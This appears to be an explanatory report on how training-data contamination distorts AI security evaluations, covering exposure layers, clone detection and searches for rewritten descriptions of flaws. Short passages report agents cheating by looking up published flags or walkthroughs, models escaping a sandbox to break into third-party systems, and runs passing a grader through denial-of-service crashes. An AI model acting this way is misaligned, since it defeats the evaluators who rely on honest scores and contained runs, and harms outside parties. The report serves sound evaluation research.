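# Training-data contamination of targets in AI security evaluations

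## What a held-out security evaluation claims and what prior exposure does to it

A security evaluation of an AI model measures how well the model can find or exploit flaws in software. The evaluator chooses a piece of software as the target, gives the model some form of access to it, and compares the model's output with a list of known flaws or a goal fixed in advance. An evaluator who calls the target held out also claims that its code, its flaws and their solutions were absent from the model's training data. The score means something different if that claim is false, and the claim is hard to check for a closed-source application.

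### How the evaluation works

The model is usually a large language model, which its developer trains on a large collection of text and code. The training data consists of that collection and the examples and exercises used in later training rounds. The training cutoff is the date after which the developer says little or no material entered the training data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a review of automated penetration testing (authorized simulated attacks on a system), that a model's stored knowledge ends at the cutoff, while new flaws and attack techniques appear daily. In most security evaluations the model works as an agent, meaning that surrounding software lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step over many rounds.

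A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner did not intend. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities often receive a record with a standard identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. A related catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts weaknesses by type, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

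Security evaluations differ in what they give the agent and what they count as success. CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, has 1,507 tasks built from past vulnerabilities in open-source projects. In its main setting, described by Ding and Wu (2026) in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, the agent receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, and must construct an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. This is a white-box test because the agent can see the source code. In a black-box test, the agent sees only what an outsider would see. In *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents receive the web address of a running application and must find and exploit whatever vulnerabilities they can. In capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which come from hacking competitions, the contestant must break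 into a deliberately vulnerable system or reverse-engineer a piece of software to recover a secret string called the flag.

In an invented example, a company owns a closed-source invoicing application that has 400,000 lines of first-party code (written by or for the company) and depends on 1.6 million lines of third-party libraries. The company's reviewers have confirmed 40 flaws and never requested CVE records for them. An evaluator gives an agent the application, asks it to report vulnerabilities, and counts how many of the 40 it finds.

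### From one target to unseen software

The evaluator wants to conclude that a model which finds a certain share of the 40 flaws in the invoicing application would find a similar share in other software of the same kind that it has never seen. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term external validity for whether a measurement generalizes beyond the study that produced it. The evaluator's inference depends on ordinary sampling assumptions, such as that the application's flaws are typical. It also assumes that the model found the flaws by a method it can use on other software.

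Prior exposure can make that second assumption false. Suppose the model would find 12 of the 40 flaws by analysing the code, and remembers enough about five others to report them as well. The evaluator records 17 out of 40, or 42.5%, and cannot tell from the score that five were remembered. On a comparable application that the model had not been exposed to, it would find about 30%.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the claimed capability. If a model has read about a vulnerability, exploiting it can still support a claim that the model can exploit published vulnerabilities, but not a claim that it discovers unknown ones. For the invoicing application, contamination therefore means prior exposure that gives the model knowledge the evaluation claims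 it lacked.

### Three layers of exposure

The most obvious form of prior exposure is training on the target itself. A contractor might upload the invoicing application's repository to a public code host, with its full version history. The code alone would familiarize a model with the program's layout without identifying the faulty lines. The history could reveal much more, because a commit that fixes a flaw shows where it was and what kind it was, and a test added with the fix may contain an input that triggers the flaw.

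Derived material is content made from the target or its flaws: an advisory, a patch note, a manual, a write-up or a paraphrase of any of these. For example, a customer notice might warn that users could read other companies' invoices by changing a number in the export address. The notice contains no code, but it reveals the type of flaw, its rough location and most of the exploit. Some documents reveal more than others. According to Peng and colleagues, collections of attack inputs supply methods for exploiting a given type of vulnerability, and write-ups record whole attacks, while standards such as CWE support only general reasoning.

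Rewording makes derived material hard to find by searching for matching text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define a semantic duplicate as a training item that looks different from a test item but shares its logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found such duplicates for two programming benchmarks, and no single standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of them.

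Angulo and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They count a paraphrased test item as direct exposure, because keeping the item private would have prevented it. Their "derivative" type covers exposure to the documents from which someone wrote the item, which keeping the item private can't prevent. They list cybersecurity among the fields where derivative exposure is endemic, since experts there tend to document the right answer publicly before anyone builds a test on it. This problem doesn't affect the 40 invoicing flaws if the company really did keep its review private.

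Keeping an application secret does not prevent a model from having seen the components and patterns the application shares with other software. Four fifths of the invoicing application's two million lines come from elsewhere. Its first-party code may contain public material too. For example, a file-upload routine that a developer copied from an online tutorial might fail to check where it writes the file. A model that had learned about the tutorial's mistake could recognize it and know an input that exploits it, but it would still have to find the routine and work out whether an outsider can reach it. Some design patterns are so common in training data that a model can apply a familiar template to code it has never seen. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a distributional form of contamination. Knowledge of a popular library also helps on other applications that use the library, so it does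 not spoil the inference in the way a leaked repository does, and whether it should count as contamination is disputed.

Several benchmarks release information about the target in steps, which gives indirect evidence of how much a partial disclosure helps an agent. In the web tasks of AgentCyberRange, the agent first gets only the application's address. The next level adds which addresses within the application are vulnerable, and the most informative level adds the type of each vulnerability. GPT-5.5, running in the coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of these tasks without hints and 33.0% with the more concrete hints. CyberGym describes the flaw and can add a crash report and then the fix. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) avoids those two additions because they leak parts of the solution. The original paper, *CyberGym* (2025), reported that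 both greatly raised the success of an agent built on GPT-4.1, now an old model. These results come from hints given directly to the agent. An advisory partly remembered from training would presumably help less, and even the explicit hints left two thirds of the web tasks unsolved.

### The chain from availability to use

For any given piece of material to have raised a score, five things must all be true.

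1. Availability: the material was public, or someone who gathers training data had access to it.
2. Collection: a copy of it entered a corpus.
3. Training: the developer used that copy to train the model under test, and not merely some other model.
4. Learning: the model retained something from it that bears on the target.
5. Use: the model drew on what it had retained while solving the task.

Showing that a model was trained on material about a target establishes prior exposure. The exposure becomes prior familiarity only if the model learns from that material, and it affects the score only if the model uses what it learned during the evaluation. Each of these steps can fail, and for most of them there is evidence of failure, or at least reason for doubt.

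A public dataset is not necessarily in a model's training data. PrimeVul, a public dataset of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, is the kind of data one would expect commercial models to have been trained on. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research with language models, tested whether commercial models could reproduce it and got no matches in 100 attempts, even with a 75% word overlap counted as a match. The study also found no PrimeVul content in Common Crawl, the large public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training data. The zero matches are only weak evidence that PrimeVul was not collected, since a model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it, and the study does not rule out private data sources.

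Developers filter the corpus before training and rarely publish it. *PentestEval* (2025), a penetration-testing benchmark, acknowledges that it cannot directly check whether a model's training data covered a particular vulnerability, so it compares each CVE's disclosure date with the model's cutoff. Training also goes beyond web text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that CTF platforms are now also used to train models through reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). A model could therefore have trained on a challenge that no search of a text corpus would find.

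Exposure to a benchmark during training does not necessarily lead a model to memorize it. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré (2026) compared how eight open-source code models handle data they have probably seen with how they handle novel inputs, across 19 datasets. On CVEFixes and Defects4J, two datasets often suspected of leakage, the advantage from memorization was unexpectedly low for every model. Djiré suggests that the models may be generalizing. The result does not rule out memorization of those datasets by other models, and a measure of memorization can miss knowledge that a model has absorbed in a more general form.

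*Data Contamination* (2022) is the classic demonstration of the difference between memorizing test data and exploiting it. The paper trained BERT, an early language model that is tiny by present standards, on Wikipedia mixed with the labelled test items of a later task. It then measured separately how well BERT had memorized the labels and how much better it did on items it had seen. Both effects occurred, but BERT did not always exploit what it had memorized. The experiment establishes that memorization and exploitation are distinct quantities, but its results for BERT should not be used to estimate rates for current agents.

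If any step in this chain did not happen, that piece of material did not contaminate that model's evaluation. Good evidence of use, such as an agent describing a detail of the application that nothing in its input contained, implies that every earlier step happened too. Evidence about a middle step is less conclusive. The evaluator also has to assess each piece of material separately. In the invoicing example, the first-party code was probably never available, unless someone leaked it or pasted it into an outside service that retains data. A popular open-source library is certainly available and was very likely collected.

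### Answers found during the run, and faulty scores

An agent can also obtain a solution without having trained on it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for cases where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. CAISI distinguishes this from training-data contamination, where the model trained on the benchmark, and notes that solution contamination can happen even when the benchmark postdates the model's release. Its reviewers found GPT-5 downloading a published walkthrough of a CTF challenge and searching it for the flag. They also found that agents had discovered a flag in a configuration file accidentally left in the test environment, so solution contamination does not require internet access.

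Even specialists can confuse memorization from training with retrieval during the test. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave a CTF agent a web-search tool, and its success on an established benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since human contestants also search the web, but the logs contained 71 cases in which the agent searched for a published flag or write-up. A survey by He and colleagues lists these as 71 "memorization events", although the agent was looking the answers up. The two problems need different remedies. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge the exploitability of flaws in third-party components, strips the version history from its targets and keeps its answers private and outside the agent's container. Such measures block retrieval but don't address what a model has already learned in training. Containment can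 also fail. Angulo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, models being tested on a cyber benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into third-party systems, though accounts conflict on whether the break-in reached an answer key.

Faulty scoring, in which the scorer accepts runs it should reject, is a separate problem from prior exposure. Hamin and Edelman call it grader gaming when a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, at least 4.8% of logged runs passed by crashing the server with generic denial-of-service attacks instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Runs can also pass wrongly without grader gaming. Ding and Wu examined a full CyberGym run by the model GLM-5.3 and found inputs that passed by triggering a different defect, which the repaired version also happened to fix. Counting only inputs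 that triggered the intended flaw lowered the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%, though these verdicts relied partly on a language model and still need independent validation.

Scoring errors can also make a model look worse than it is. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose scoring penetration-testing agents by matching their reports to a list of known flaws, and warn that such lists are rarely complete for realistic targets. If the agent found a real 41st flaw in the invoicing application, the scorer would mark it as a false alarm until a reviewer confirmed it and added it to the list.

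## Listing and measuring the code an application shares with public software

To judge what a model could have learned about the invoicing application from its training data, an evaluator has to list the parts the application shares with public software, measure how closely they match the public versions, and count how many of the 40 flaws depend on them.

Commercial software normally contains a large share of public code. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 commercial codebases that the company audited between November 2024 and October 2025. The auditors found open-source components in 98% of them and an average of 1,180 components per application, up from 911 a year earlier. Synopsys, which published an earlier edition, reported that 77% of all the code in the 1,067 codebases it scanned in 2023 came from open source. Black Duck sells the scanners that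 find such components, so it has an interest in stressing how many there are. The codebases are also not a random sample, because clients ordered the audits for mergers, regulatory compliance or internal risk reviews. Even so, the invoicing application's 80% share of third-party code looks ordinary.

### Declared dependencies

The inventory begins with the libraries that developers declare in a manifest, such as package.json for JavaScript or pom.xml for Java. A package manager downloads these libraries and any others they need. The developers did not choose these additional libraries, called transitive dependencies, which make up 64% of the open-source components in a typical codebase, according to Black Duck. The evaluator should therefore take the list from the finished build that the agent will attack, where every component appears with its exact version.

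If the company already has a software bill of materials (SBOM), a formal inventory of components, the evaluator should check how many levels of dependencies it covers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, requires an SBOM that covers at least the direct dependencies. An SBOM that meets only this minimum could leave out most of the components.

For each component, the evaluator records the name, version, number of lines and release date, and whether the company has modified it. The evaluator can compare the release date with the model's training cutoff, but a library release that postdates the cutoff may still consist mostly of code that was public long before it. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) measured how much code repeats across the versions of a project, using a random sample of 306 public repositories. When a commit changed a file, about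 nine tenths of the file's content had existed before.

The model may also have trained on an older version of the code than the one in the target. Developers of code models usually remove near-identical files from their training data, keeping one from each group. When Chopra ran a widely used script for this on whole version histories, it kept the current version of only 40–52% of files, because it ignores dates when choosing which file to keep. This problem doesn't arise in the same form in most training sets, which have held a single snapshot of each repository. But even in The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code for training models, 17% of files had a newer version in their own repository, according to earlier work that Chopra cites. Some of the newer versions contained bug fixes, so a model can learn vulnerable code without training on the fix.

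Commercial applications tend to use old components, which people have had years to discuss publicly. Black Duck found that 68% of components were more than two years old, and that 41% were at least ten versions behind the latest release.

### Undeclared copies

Black Duck's auditors found 84% of the open-source components through manifests and package managers. They needed snippet matching, analysis of compiled files or manual review to find the other 16%. At that rate, an evaluator who relied only on manifests and package managers would miss nearly one component in six.

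Whole libraries copied into the repository are the easiest to find. They are often in a folder named something like "vendor" or "third_party", and the evaluator can compute a hash of each file (a short number that changes if the file changes at all) and look it up among the hashes of public releases. If the company has modified its copy, making it a fork, the modified files will not match. The untouched files still will, and old copyright notices or unusual function names often reveal where the modified files came from.

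Applications built with the same framework may also share generated code. When a developer starts a project, the framework may create folders, configuration and standard routines, known as scaffolding, and other tools may generate code later. Savenkov (2026), in *CIDR*, describes a collection of 4,687 proprietary repositories in which automatically generated code made up 18.3% of lines, by a heuristic count. A company might reasonably regard that code as its own, though thousands of other projects may contain nearly the same files. The evaluator can check for scaffolding by generating an empty project with the same framework version and comparing it with the application.

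Copied snippets are smaller and harder to trace. *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017) looked for Python code that appears on both GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. According to *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), that comparison covered 290 million function definitions and 1.9 million snippets. Some Stack Overflow answers had been copied into GitHub projects, while others quoted code from established libraries such as Django. A match therefore shows that the application shares code with a public page, but not which of them had it first. The ten most duplicated blocks on each site were only two lines long, which is a reason to ignore very short matches.

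Code that the application sends to browsers or packages in a mobile app needs separate treatment because build tools merge many libraries into one file, shorten names and strip comments. *Thou Shalt Not Depend on Me* (2018) identified JavaScript libraries on websites by comparing file hashes with a catalogue of 19,099 known hashes and by checking the running page for identifying information that libraries expose. Neither method detected heavily modified copies. Bundling makes detection harder because the same package can have many different syntax structures in different applications, as *Unbundle-Rewrite-Rebundle* (2024) explains. For other shipped code, *Insecure Ingredients?* (2025), a study of packages bundled into web pages, cites the specialized detectors LibD, for Android apps, and LibAM, for compiled programs. An evaluator who has the source code can avoid most of this work by making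 the inventory before the build tools run.

The bundle may also contain first-party code. Anyone who can load the invoicing application's pages can download that code, so the inventory should mark it as exposed even if the server code has never left the company.

### Four types of clone

Researchers call a copied or closely similar piece of code a clone, and they distinguish four types by how much the code has changed. In the invoicing application, the upload routine that a developer took from an online tutorial could be a clone of any type.

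| Type | How the clone differs from the original | Example: the upload routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only in layout and comments | The developer pasted the code and removed the tutorial's comments |
| 2 | Also in names, data types or constant values | The developer renamed the variables and changed the destination folder |
| 3 | Also in some of its statements | The developer added a check on the size of the file |
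| 4 | In its whole text, though it does the same job | The developer read the tutorial and wrote a new routine with a different library |

Every version in the table could still save the file under whatever path the user supplies, which is the flaw. The methods below find Type 1 clones easily and Type 2 and 3 clones with some care. They mostly miss Type 4 clones and other semantic duplicates.

Close copies may be more common than distant ones. *Code Duplication and Reuse in Jupyter Notebooks* (2020) reports 5,872 duplicates of the first three types among 78,020 blocks of notebook code, and most of the duplicates were Type 1 or Type 2. However, the search measured how many characters differ between two blocks, which makes close copies easier to find.

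### Fingerprints, Jaccard similarity and containment

A detector first splits each file into tokens, which are its names, operators, brackets and other basic units. It then slides a window of *n* tokens along the file and converts the contents of each window, called an n-gram or shingle, into a number. The distinct numbers are the file's fingerprints. Two files that share a passage of at least *n* tokens share fingerprints, wherever the passage appears in each file.

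One changed token can alter up to *n* fingerprints. Adding a line to a copied function changes only the windows that touch the new line, but renaming a variable that occurs every few tokens can eliminate nearly all the matches. Some detectors replace every name with the same placeholder before computing fingerprints, which lets them catch Type 2 clones but produces more accidental matches.

Two formulas turn shared fingerprints into a score. Let *A* be the fingerprints of a file in the target and *B* those of a public file. Jaccard similarity divides the number they share by the number in either file:

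J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Containment divides the shared number by the size of the target file alone:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Suppose a file in the invoicing application has 200 fingerprints, and 150 of them also occur in a public file that has 1,000. Together, the files have 200 + 1,000 − 150 = 1,050 distinct fingerprints, so their Jaccard similarity is 150/1,050, or about 0.14. The containment is 150/200, or 0.75, because three quarters of the application file's fingerprints also occur in the public file. A detector that reports only pairs with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7 would miss this overlap.

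Lowering the threshold slightly would not help. When *A* is the smaller set, Jaccard similarity cannot exceed |A|/|B|, so here it would be at most 0.2 even if the company's file were an exact extract from the public one. At a threshold of 0.7, a file with 200 fingerprints can match only public files with 285 or fewer.

Containment can also miss copied code if the evaluator computes it in only one direction. For example, the tutorial's upload routine might have 60 fingerprints, 57 of which occur in a target file with 900. Those 57 are only 6% of the target file's fingerprints but 95% of the routine's. The evaluator should therefore compute containment in both directions or compare the code function by function.

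Training-data developers mostly use Jaccard similarity because they want to remove files that are nearly identical overall. Chopra reports that the usual settings changed from a threshold of 0.85 on single tokens, in the first version of The Stack, to a threshold of 0.7 on five-token windows in later datasets. Developers who check for leaked test items have a different aim, and some use containment. For example, *daVinci-Dev* (2026) computes a "leakage ratio" for two programming benchmarks, which is the fraction of a test item's 13-token windows that also appear in a training sample.

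Comparing full sets of fingerprints is slow for billions of files, so large searches use MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity from short summaries. If all the distinct fingerprints of two files are put in random order, the first is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that both files contain it equals their Jaccard similarity. MinHash uses a hash function in place of the random order and keeps only the smallest hash value for each file. It repeats this with many hash functions, often 256, and the fraction for which the two files' smallest values match is the estimate.

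A companion method, locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), avoids comparing every pair of summaries. It cuts each summary into bands and compares two files only if they agree on at least one whole band. With 32 bands of eight values each, two files with similarity J are compared with probability 1 − (1 − J⁸)³². At a similarity of 0.8, that probability is 99.7%. For the pair in the worked case, it is about six in a million, so the search would discard the pair before applying any threshold.

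If the evaluator knows the sizes of both sets, an estimate of J also gives an estimate of containment:

C(A, B) = J × (|A| + |B|) / (|A| × (1 + J))

In the worked case, estimating J with 256 hash functions gives a standard error of about 0.02. This becomes an error of about 0.10 in the containment, so the estimate could easily come out as 0.65 or 0.85. For a single application, one can usually index the public fingerprints and count the shared ones exactly.

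### Checking the matches

A high score identifies files for someone to read. Long windows rarely match by chance. When Chopra compared commits with an unrelated repository in the same language, only 0.5% of the source text had a match of roughly 16 tokens or more, though Chopra did not keep the log of this check. Boilerplate can also produce matches. In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), a 13-word window check flagged 22.83% of one test set as overlapping with the training data. Only 2.08% had a match in both the question and the code, and no complete question-and-code pair was identical. The flagged questions included generic titles such as "Copy an array", and much of the matching code was recurring boilerplate.

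A useful control is to run the same comparison on a few unrelated applications that use the same framework. If they match public code about as often as the invoicing application does, the matches probably reflect how people usually write code in that framework. A much higher match rate for the invoicing application is better evidence of copying, as are matches that preserve an odd name or an unusual mistake.

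### Duplication in public code and in benchmarks

An older study by Lopes and colleagues examined 4.5 million GitHub projects with 428 million files, and Chopra cites its finding that 70% of the files were clones. *A Dataset for GitHub Repository Deduplication* (2020) reports that another early study, by Allamanis, compared models trained with and without duplicates and concluded that duplicates could inflate measured performance by up to 100%. Because copies are so common, an evaluator who finds a public source for a piece of code should expect more copies elsewhere. Even if a developer says it excluded that source from training, the other copies may still have been included.

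Vulnerability datasets have the same problem. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026), a paper on a tool for finding vulnerabilities, cites a study that found between 17% and 99% of samples in commonly used datasets were duplicates.

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searches for items from 83 software-engineering benchmarks in the training data of StarCoder, a 2023 code model whose developers published its training data. The researchers flagged similar pairs using MinHash and LSH, with two-token windows and a Jaccard threshold of 0.7, and experienced programmers then checked them. On average, 4.8% of the items in Python benchmarks had a duplicate in the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. The rates for the vulnerability-detection sets Devign and D2A were 0.3% and 0.1%. But all 40 programs in QuixBugs, a set of small faulty programs for testing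 repair tools, had duplicates because someone had put a copy of the benchmark on GitHub.

Only 1,950 of the 6,691 pairs that the software flagged were real duplicates. For one Java code-review benchmark, all 1,330 flagged pairs were false alarms, so counts from such a tool are unreliable without review.

The low averages may also understate the overlap. Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark items, many of them single functions, with whole training files. As in the worked case, a short function inside a long file gets a low Jaccard score even if the copy is exact. Some of the highest rates occurred in benchmarks built from short programming exercises, which people often post as separate files. The training data also ended in 2022, before several of the benchmarks with no leakage appeared. Current models train on much more data, most of it undisclosed, so the StarCoder rates can't be reliably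 applied to them.

Developers sometimes compare only the names of repositories. *MindForge* (2026) checked 562 repositories behind its training tasks against several benchmarks and found five in common, covering 17 test items. The paper argues that this did not leak solutions, partly because the benchmarks used different commits. That reason is weak, because Chopra found that in the repositories behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes, a typical fix survived in 18 later versions of the files it changed. The paper's better reason is that the model had learned to rebuild programs from compiled versions without seeing their source code, so sharing a repository did not mean that it had read the code.

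### Weighting the overlap by flaws

Dependencies make up 80% of the lines in the invoicing application, but only 8 of the 40 flaws (20%) involve them. Because the agent's score depends on flaws, the line count would greatly overstate the test's exposure. It would understate the exposure from the copied upload routine, whose 40 lines are 0.01% of the first-party code but contain one of the other 32 flaws. With that flaw included, 9 of the 40 flaws (22.5%) involve code that the inventory can trace to a public source.

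An evaluator who weights flaws by severity could reach a very different view of a target from one who only counts them. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) examines security debt, its term for known flaws that organizations have left open for more than a year. Third-party code accounted for 9.3% of this debt but 65.5% of its critical part, the flaws that are both severe and highly exploitable. The Cyentia Institute (2026), which analysed the data, puts the sample at 1.6 million applications. Veracode sells security testing, and the figures partly reflect how its tools work, because one kind of scan matches libraries against published vulnerabilities while others look for suspicious behaviour or code.

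Much of an application's code is also out of an attacker's reach. Korda and Evron's tool keeps only the functions that outside input can reach. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it kept 390 of 15,232 functions. A model's thorough knowledge of a library may therefore be irrelevant to the flaws in the test.

The eight flaws that involve dependencies differ in how exposed they are. Suppose three of them lie inside the libraries themselves, and the libraries' maintainers have published advisories. Those three were already public, even though the company kept its own review private. To report one, a model needs to recognize the vulnerable version and, if the task demands an exploit, show that the application uses the affected function. Such flaws are common. Black Duck found that several old vulnerabilities in jQuery, a JavaScript library, were each present in at least a quarter of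 the codebases it audited, though fixes had been available for years.

The other five flaws come from using a sound library in an unsafe way. For example, the invoicing application might import invoices as XML, with a parser setting that lets a malicious document read files from the server. Security guides describe this mistake in detail, but the model still has to find where it occurs in the application, as with the tutorial's upload routine.

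A flaw in first-party business logic depends on the application's own rules. For example, a customer might be able to apply the same credit note to two invoices. The model may have learned from public code that developers often forget to mark things as used, but it still has to work out what a credit note does in this application and which check is missing. If the company never published this code or a description of the flaw, the inventory gives no reason to think the model had seen the answer before.

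The evaluator should label all 40 flaws this way and note the component each involves, its closest public match and any advisory. Doing this before the agent runs keeps the score from influencing the labels.

### Shared patterns and AI-written code

Many applications resemble each other even though nobody copied anything. Developers tend to build login pages, file uploads and permission checks in a few standard ways, and they make the same mistakes. A model could guess from a page's design that changing a number in the address opens another company's invoice, even if no customer notice had mentioned the flaw.

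These resemblances to familiar flaws belong in a separate column of the inventory. Knowing a common pattern, like knowing a popular library, also helps on other applications, so subtracting every flaw of a familiar type would remove much of what a security test is meant to measure. The evaluator can describe the pattern in a sentence, such as "the server doesn't check who owns the record", that omits every detail specific to the application. If that sentence alone would lead a competent tester to the flaw, finding it is little evidence of the model's ability to understand unfamiliar code.

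Using a closed-source target does not remove such patterns. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues tested models on 35 flaws from Teamscale, a closed-source product with more than 1.7 million lines of code. They treat it as free of contamination because developers of leading models do not train on closed-source projects. That reasoning may hold for the first-party code, and the test limits the help from known library flaws because the models saw only the files that the company's own fixes had changed. But 25 of the flaws concerned access control and the other ten were injection flaws, and public security writing covers both types very heavily.

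AI coding assistants are a newer reason that applications resemble public software. Black Duck argues that they repeat patterns from their training data, possibly including vulnerable ones, and favour the popular libraries that appear there most often. The company sells checks on the assistants' output and bases its argument on how they work, but Dozono and colleagues cite research consistent with it, in which language models preferred open-source languages and libraries even where a closed-source project had more suitable ones. An assistant can also closely reproduce a passage of public code without identifying its source.

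New code may therefore still be familiar to a model. Suppose an AI assistant wrote a permissions module for the invoicing application last month. The module is newer than the training data of any model released before then, and a search for copied text might find nothing, but its design could still follow an example that the model under test has seen many times. The resemblance might be even greater if that model or a closely related one wrote the module, though this effect is plausible rather than measured.

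The company may not know which parts an AI assistant wrote. In a Black Duck survey, 11% of respondents described their use of AI coding tools as unverified or unmonitored. When choosing repositories for *CIDR*, Savenkov asked contributors to confirm that people had written the code, and excluded repositories where AI tools had largely replaced human authors. An evaluator with only one application to test can't be so selective, but can ask the developers which modules they wrote with an assistant and mark the flaws in those modules. If nobody knows how a module was written, the inventory should list it as "unknown" rather than "human-written".

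## Finding public descriptions and rewritten versions of the target

A code inventory will miss written descriptions of a flaw. Suppose the invoicing company repairs the page where customers apply credit notes and mentions the repair in its release notes. Training on those notes could direct a model to that page, even though they contain none of the application's code. The evaluator therefore also has to search for descriptions and rewritten versions of the target, and record whether each document reveals where a flaw is, what type it is or how to exploit it.

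### What each kind of document reveals

Even a closed-source application can have a lot of public text about it. Customers need manuals, and developers who connect other software to it need documentation of its API, the set of requests that other programs can send it. Each request goes to an endpoint, an address within the application, such as the one that exports an invoice. The company, its customers and outside researchers may also write about the application's faults.

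| Document | Location of the flaw | Type of flaw | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User manual | Describes features without singling out faulty ones | No | No |
| API documentation | Lists endpoints without singling out faulty ones | Rarely | Shows only how to write a valid request |
| Support thread | Often, through a page name or error message | Sometimes, through the symptoms | Sometimes, as steps that reproduce the problem |
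| Release note | Often, as the repaired feature or endpoint | Sometimes, in vague terms | Rarely |
| Security advisory | Usually the component and the affected versions | Usually | Sometimes |
| Bug-bounty report | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Full audit report | Yes, often down to the line | Yes | Often |
| Conference talk | Usually | Yes | Often, as a demonstration |
| Leaked file | Source code contains the flaw unmarked, while an issue tracker may mark it | An issue tracker usually does | Test files may contain one |

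In a bug-bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. The reports usually stay private unless the company agrees to publish them, so the company should be able to list the public ones. Audit reports often exist in two versions, and the short one for customers may give only the number of findings at each severity level.

Support threads are easy to overlook because the people who write them often don't know they are describing a vulnerability. For example, a customer who asks why an invoice with a negative quantity increased their balance has publicly described a working exploit.

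Manuals can help a model find flaws in business logic. If a manual says that a customer can use each credit note only once, a model that remembers this has an obvious rule to test. But the rule doesn't reveal that the application fails to enforce it, so the evaluator should record it as background, not as a description of the flaw.

### Searching by name, message, endpoint and identifier

The evaluator first asks the company for every name the product has had, including internal code names and names that resellers use. The evaluator can then search with broad terms, followed by narrower ones.

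1. Search for each product name together with words such as "vulnerability", "security update", "changelog" and "bypass". Cover the company's help pages, CVE records, bug-bounty sites, user forums, transcripts of talks and public code hosts.
2. Search for unusual error messages in quotation marks. Customers paste these into forums without naming the product, so the first search can miss their threads.
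3. Search for distinctive endpoints and parameter names. The results may include copies of the API documentation and programs that customers wrote to use the API. A path like "/login" is too common to be useful.
4. Search code hosts and text-sharing sites for identifiers that occur only on the server, such as the names of database tables, configuration keys and internal functions. A match suggests that code, a log or a configuration file has leaked.

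For each document, the evaluator notes the publication date, the flaw it describes and how much it reveals. A list of the searches that found nothing is also useful, because it lets others judge how thorough the search was.

The model may have trained on pages that the company has since changed or deleted. Web archives show what a page used to say. The evaluator can also look up the company's help site in Common Crawl's public index to see which pages the crawl copied and when.

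Careless searches can leak the target's flaws. A query that combines the product's name with an endpoint and the words "read other customers' invoices" reveals to the search provider a flaw that the company may never have published. It is safer to search for only the name and the endpoint, download the results and look for descriptions of the flaw offline.

### Searching for rewritten descriptions

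A word search would not connect a customer notice that "some users could see documents from other organizations" with an entry in the reviewers' list such as "missing ownership check in invoice export". Spiesberger and colleagues developed a way to search for such semantic duplicates on a large scale. They used it to search the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for duplicates of four public benchmarks: MBPP (beginners' Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and the murder mysteries from MuSR, which the reader can solve by deduction.

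The search begins with an embedding model, which converts a passage of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v* measures how close the passages are:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and unrelated passages score much lower. The researchers embedded a 1% sample of the data from pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, and all the data from the later rounds. Embedding this text, about 260 GB in total, took two days on eight high-end processors. They compared every benchmark item with every embedded passage. For MBPP and CodeForces, they then selected 100 passages per item from each of five training datasets, either the 100 closest or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%.

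Two passages can be close in meaning without sharing a solution, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each selected pair. It flagged a pair as duplicates if the training task was the same as the test task, or a broader task whose solution would also solve the test task. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked whether the training passage in each flagged pair supplied the method the test item required.

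The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. It recognized at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training task was broader.

All the MBPP items and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among their closest 100 passages. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their single closest match, so someone who read only the top result would have missed most of the problems with duplicates. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds because they searched a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. False alarms, however, would inflate the figures. At a rate of 5%, 100 unrelated passages would produce about five apparent duplicates, so the second review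 was essential. This risk matters less for MBPP because about 90% of its items had a duplicate as their closest match.

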